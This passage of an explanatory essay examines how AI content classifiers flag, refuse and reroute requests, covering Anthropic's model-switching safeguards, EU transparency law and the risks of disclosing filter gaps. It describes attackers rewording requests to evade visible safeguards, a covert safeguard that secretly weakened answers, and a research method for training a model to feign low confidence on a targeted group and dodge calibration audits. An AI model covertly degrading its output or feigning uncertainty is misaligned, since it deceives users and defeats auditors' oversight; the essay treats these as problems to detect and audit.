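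In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed that margin. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content, to describe benign uses in more detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from these rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests were switched to the less capable model about 85% less often. Fable 5 now handles most questions about lab results or symptoms, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

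If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least 85 of every 100 earlier switches affected requests that the new classifier lets through. That gives some idea of how much the original caution hindered biology users. Readers cannot calculate the false positive rate, because Anthropic did not publish how many biology requests were harmless or how many of those the classifier still blocks. The announcement does not include recall either.

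What happens to a request depends on the model as well as the question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5.5 hands dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, while Opus 5 does not switch models on biology because it is less capable in that field. Neither model provides a substitute answer when someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning. Anthropic thus adjusts its caution to the harm a model could do, which is sensible even if the classifier is equally uncertain in each case.

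### What developers and users see

Developers receive a refusal as a normal response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a field that names one of five policy areas: cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, extraction of reasoning, or general harms. The field is empty if the refusal fits none of these areas. The response includes no score, so developers cannot distinguish a clearly dangerous request from one in the safety margin.

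Anthropic's own apps switch to another model by default and notify the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic extended these notices to requests about building frontier language models only after an outcry over a hidden safeguard. Developers using the programming interface have to turn switching on, either by naming up to three substitute models or by letting Anthropic choose one for each category. Otherwise, their users get the refusal.

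The category reaches other software. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can retry a refused request on another model. According to UK AISI's documentation, if every model declines, Inspect passes the category on with the final refusal. If a classifier produced a value for unfamiliar input, that value could be passed on in the same way.

If the substitute model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try later. Anthropic warns that this happens in heavy traffic when there isn't enough capacity. Ordinary monitoring may miss these refusals because it counts errors, and a refusal isn't recorded as one. Waymo's cars had a similar capacity problem when too many of them sent requests for remote confirmation at once.

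One false alarm can affect a whole conversation. In the apps, later messages go to the less capable model until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again. On the API, Anthropic remembers the switch for about an hour. The classifiers also check files, search results and memory, so text the user never wrote can cause the switch.

Anthropic charges for requests in three categories (biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction) even when it blocks them before producing any output. It does this to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A researcher whose harmless biology request triggers the classifier pays for both the blocked request and the substitute model's answer, although a credit offsets part of the cost of switching.

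Anthropic says it chose the categories because they produce few false positives, but its two explanations differ. The developer documentation cites low volumes of false positives and the help page cites the lowest false positive rates, but neither gives figures. A category with 50 false positives among 1,000 harmless requests has a lower volume but a higher rate (5%) than one with 500 among 100,000 (0.5%).

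Organisations doing security or life-science work can apply for looser restrictions through verification programmes. Like OpenAI's age check, these programmes use evidence about the user to resolve doubts that can't be resolved from the message alone.

### Doubt about the training data

None of these products has a documented output that measures how much a message differs from the filter's training data. OpenAI's scores can show that a message is near the threshold, AWS reports disagreement about meaning, and Qwen3Guard labels content whose harmfulness depends on context. If a filter confidently misclassified an unfamiliar message, none of these signals would flag it.

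Anthropic's safety margin comes closer, because it responds to a known weakness of the classifier. The company's first biology classifier could not separate benign from dual-use requests precisely, so the company blocked nearly the whole subject until it had better training data. The margin protects against mistakes without a novelty detector, but only in a subject that someone has identified in advance. If the classifier mistook an unusual request for clearly benign small talk, the request would fall outside the margin.

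Vendors mostly disclose information about training data in general notices. Microsoft lists the eight languages on which it trained and tested Azure's main text filters: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to run their own tests. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the model is more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages, but gives no figures for individual languages.

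A customer can apply Microsoft's notice to each message by putting a language detector in front of the filter. The detector could send anything outside the eight languages to a multilingual guard or to a reviewer who reads the language. This would catch the Swahili message with little overhead, but it would miss an English message in an unfamiliar format, such as a transcript of tool calls, because the notice covers only languages.

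How customers use the existing signals is unknown. The vendors' documentation has no figures on how many developers check Azure's error message, how often AWS returns "ambiguous", or how many applications switch models after a refusal. Without these figures, there is no direct evidence of whether customers would act on a warning about unfamiliar input if a vendor added one.

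## Who should be told, and what telling them costs

A vendor that adds warnings about unfamiliar input to its filter must choose who receives them. The fourth premise, that the gain outweighs the false alarms and the exposure, may hold for some recipients but not others. The software that sent the message to the filter can act on a warning at once. The operator can study a month of warnings together. Users care mostly about what happens to their own messages. The public includes researchers and regulators who want to check the filter, but also attackers.

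The warning can be a signal attached to each input or a standing description of the languages, topics and formats in the filter's training data. Microsoft's list of eight languages is a short standing description. The table shows what each recipient could do if the filter had no Swahili training data.

| Recipient | With a signal for each input | With a standing description |
|---|---|---|
| Calling system | Sends the message to a multilingual guard or a Swahili reader | Applies a language rule written in advance |
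| Operator | Counts the warnings and collects Swahili examples | Chooses another filter before launching in Kenya |
| User | Learns why a message has to wait, and can object | Learns that the filter may misjudge Swahili |
| Public | Sees totals, if the operator publishes them | Compares filters and presses vendors to fill gaps |

A standing description of the filter's gaps causes no delays, but the vendor can list only the gaps it knows about. A signal for each input could flag an odd format that nobody thought to list, but the novelty detector that produces it will raise some false alarms and miss some unusual inputs.

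### Appeals as a check on the filter

Users can appeal only the decisions they know about, and outsiders can learn something about the filter from those appeals. Davy gives an example from Meta in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, the company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that at least some of the extra actions were mistakes.

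Operators can't infer a filter's error rate from appeals, because some people appeal more readily than others. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 English messages and 1,000 Swahili ones. If senders appeal 10% of the English blocks but only 2% of the Swahili ones, perhaps because the appeal form is in English, the operator receives 100 English appeals and 20 Swahili ones. The filter would seem to treat Swahili speakers better, although it made the same number of mistakes in both languages. Appeals also reveal few of the threats a filter misses, since the senders have no reason to complain.

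Complaints can still improve a filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* asks users to report requests that the classifiers wrongly blocked, and says these reports help the company narrow its safeguards. Users who object to a block could also supply harmless Swahili examples like those that repaired the detector in MOOD. Someone who reads Swahili would have to check the examples first, because an attacker could claim that a harmful message is harmless.

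### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers social media and other online platforms. When a platform restricts something, Article 17 requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons", as quoted in ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025). Platforms must also submit anonymised copies of these statements, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024). The statements cover only restrictions, so they don't record the harmful posts that a filter passed.

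Article 15 covers filters as a whole. It requires providers to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Most small firms are exempt. The European Commission says the reporting duty began in February 2024 and requires at least one report a year. The largest platforms report twice a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

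An accuracy figure can be true but of little use to readers, because a filter that passes everything is nearly always right when harmful posts are rare. Davy calls the information that platforms have published under Article 15 "essentially meaningless" and argues for precision and recall instead. Companies already calculate these for internal use. The law itself also specifies its metrics, so they are hard to change.

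Article 42, in Prighter's copy, requires the largest platforms to go further and break down their accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states. This comes close to a public report on where training data is sparse. A platform whose filter does badly in Maltese would have to show it. But the article requires no figure for Swahili, which is not an official language of any member state, and no breakdown by topic or format.

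Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to inform a different audience, the deployers, which are the organisations that use these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, the instructions for use must state the expected level of accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also cover performance on specific groups and relevant information about the training data.

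If the guard counted as high-risk, a vendor that knows it performs worse in Swahili would have to tell deployers. A chat filter does not automatically count as high-risk. The phrase "when appropriate" also gives the vendor some discretion, and the article does not require publication. It does not mention a warning for each input either, but it does require the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and a novelty signal could help with that.

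These duties have costs and limits. ITIF, a technology think tank that criticises the DSA's burden, argues that companies facing different rules in each jurisdiction often follow the strictest set. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's reporting under the DSA, cites earlier research that found transparency alone does not ensure accountability. Publishing an error rate for Maltese helps Maltese users only if a regulator, a customer or the platform acts on it.

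### What a warning gives an attacker

How much a public warning helps an attacker depends on what the system does with the unfamiliar message. If it sends every such message to a competent reviewer, the attacker gains little from seeing the warning. If it passes the message anyway, the warning shows the attacker a weakness they can still exploit.

The risk of disclosing a gap also depends on its type. Anyone can find out whether a filter handles Swahili by trying it, and Meta and Microsoft already publish the languages they trained on. A list of dangerous subjects with few training examples would be more useful to an attacker and harder to compile from outside. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors already know how to disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. A public list of the classifier's weakest subjects could save them a lot of work.

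The operator can reduce this exposure by giving outsiders less detail. Telling customers that a filter is weaker in Swahili helps them choose between filters, while returning a novelty score for every message gives an attacker much more useful information. But users who get less detail also have less to base an appeal on.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over whether users should know that a safeguard had acted on their request forced Anthropic to explain how it weighed visibility against exposure. The dispute bears only indirectly on novelty warnings, because it did not concern whether a filter should report that an input is unfamiliar.

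Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June with visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and a hidden one for the development of frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. When the hidden safeguard triggered, Anthropic did not notify the user or switch the request to another model. It made the answer less useful by methods such as modifying the prompt, according to the original wording quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

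The company had publicly disclosed the practice in a paragraph of its 319-page system card, but it did not tell users when they were affected. Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

Critics objected both to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. A notice would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about power. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but called hiding it a serious mistake.

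Hidden safeguards also mislead people who test models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. A separate log recorded each switch to another model, so the evaluators could score the unaffected tasks separately. If Anthropic had secretly weakened the answers, the evaluators would have mistaken the safeguard's effects for the model's limits.

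Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would switch to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that this takes time. Anthropic could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and ship them quickly "with very few false positives". It called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

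It also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Suppose a hidden classifier catches 90 of 100 forbidden requests and wrongly catches ten harmless ones. Once it is visible, some people reword their requests, and it catches only 60. To get back to 90, the company has to make the classifier cover more borderline requests, and the classifier might then catch 100 harmless ones. These invented figures show how making a classifier visible can lead it to wrongly catch more requests from honest users.

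A weakness of Anthropic's argument is that users do not report false positives they cannot see, so the company's claim of "very few" rested on its own measurements. A visible safeguard may make more mistakes at first, but users can help find them. Anthropic's visible biology classifier, for example, became much narrower within two months.

To deter attacks, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, and these charges also apply to frontier model development. They resumed on 24 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The short sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation has 412 input tokens, which would cost a third of a cent at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million. A hundred thousand such refusals would cost about $330, so the charge alone would not deter a well-funded group. But longer requests cost more, and every refusal counts against the account's rate limit.

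### Uncertainty as a pretext

Openness can also protect users from the operator. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long review, hoping they will give up. A regulator who counts rejections would see nothing unusual.

The researchers showed that a company can build such a model. It trains the model normally on most people but teaches it low confidence on a chosen group. For that group, the training target is

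correct label: ε + (1 − ε) / C

every other label: (1 − ε) / C

where C is the number of labels and ε is a small number. With two labels and ε = 0.2, the correct label gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. The model still chooses the right label, but a system that abstains below 0.8 would abstain on nearly the whole group.

The table shows four of their tests. The last column gives the gap between confidence and accuracy in the confidence range that the manipulation targeted.

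| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy, before and after | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 11.4 |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 9.2 |
| Age from a photo | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 32.9 |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 58.5 |

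Accuracy hardly changed, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the manipulation. A calibration check, which compares confidence with accuracy, exposes it. In the loan test, the model classified 93.7% of the targeted applicants correctly, although its training had pushed its confidence towards 60%. If that confidence had been well calibrated, only about 60% of those classifications would have been correct.

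A company may not want to hand its model to an auditor. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The company commits to one version of its model and runs it on examples that the auditor supplies. It then proves that confidence and accuracy differ by no more than an agreed tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

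The proof took 0.42 seconds per example for the loan model. For the model that estimates age from photos, the researchers gave figures of 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per example, so an audit with 1,000 photos would take almost four days. Guard models with billions of parameters are far larger than that image model, so their proofs would probably take much more time and communication.

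Even when the proof is valid, the auditor's examples have to include the targeted group. Detection got worse as the researchers removed more of that group from the reference data. An auditor with no labelled Swahili messages would have the same gap as the training data and could not tell whether a guard's uncertainty about Swahili was real.

A failed audit does not prove bad intent either, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. WildGuard, the best-calibrated open guard on prompts, had an average calibration error of 14.4 points. The loan manipulation produced a gap of only 11.4 points, so a tolerance strict enough to catch it would also fail a guard that nobody had manipulated on some kinds of data.

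The proof checks calibration error by comparing confidence with accuracy, so it doesn't work for a novelty detector, whose score is a distance from the training data rather than a probability of being right. To avoid this check, a dishonest operator could claim that certain people's messages are "unfamiliar" instead of "uncertain". An auditor would need a different test, such as comparing the detector's scores for similar messages from different groups.

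### Telling the operator but not the user

Reporting unfamiliar inputs only to the calling system and the operator would preserve most of the gain from better routing and retraining. They choose the reviewer and collect the examples missing from the training data, which a user cannot do. Keeping the log private also hides the signal from attackers.

Telling operators but not attackers works only if they are different people. Anyone who runs a downloaded guard can read its scores, so its developer can't hide them. On a paid service, an attacker can become an operator by opening a developer account. A vendor could limit the signal to organisations whose identity it has checked. It could also act against a business's individual customers instead of the whole business. Since October 2026, businesses that build on Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which customer sent each request, so that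 Anthropic can restrict only that customer. In a beta feature, Anthropic then notifies the business of the restriction.

If users are not told when the filter flags their messages, they lose their protection against wrong or dishonest decisions. A Swahili speaker whose greeting is held for review cannot object without knowing this, and the operator loses a complaint that could have improved the filter. The case for notifying users is therefore strongest when the system blocks a message, delays it or sends it to a weaker model. When the message goes through as usual, the user has nothing to appeal, and a private warning is enough.

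The notice could include what happened to the message and how to object, without the novelty score. The detailed reason could go to the operator and, if there is a complaint, to an auditor. "Your message is waiting for a person to check it" would fit an ambiguous joke, a possible threat or a language the filter does not know. An attacker would learn little from it about the training data, but the Swahili speaker would know that the greeting had not yet arrived.
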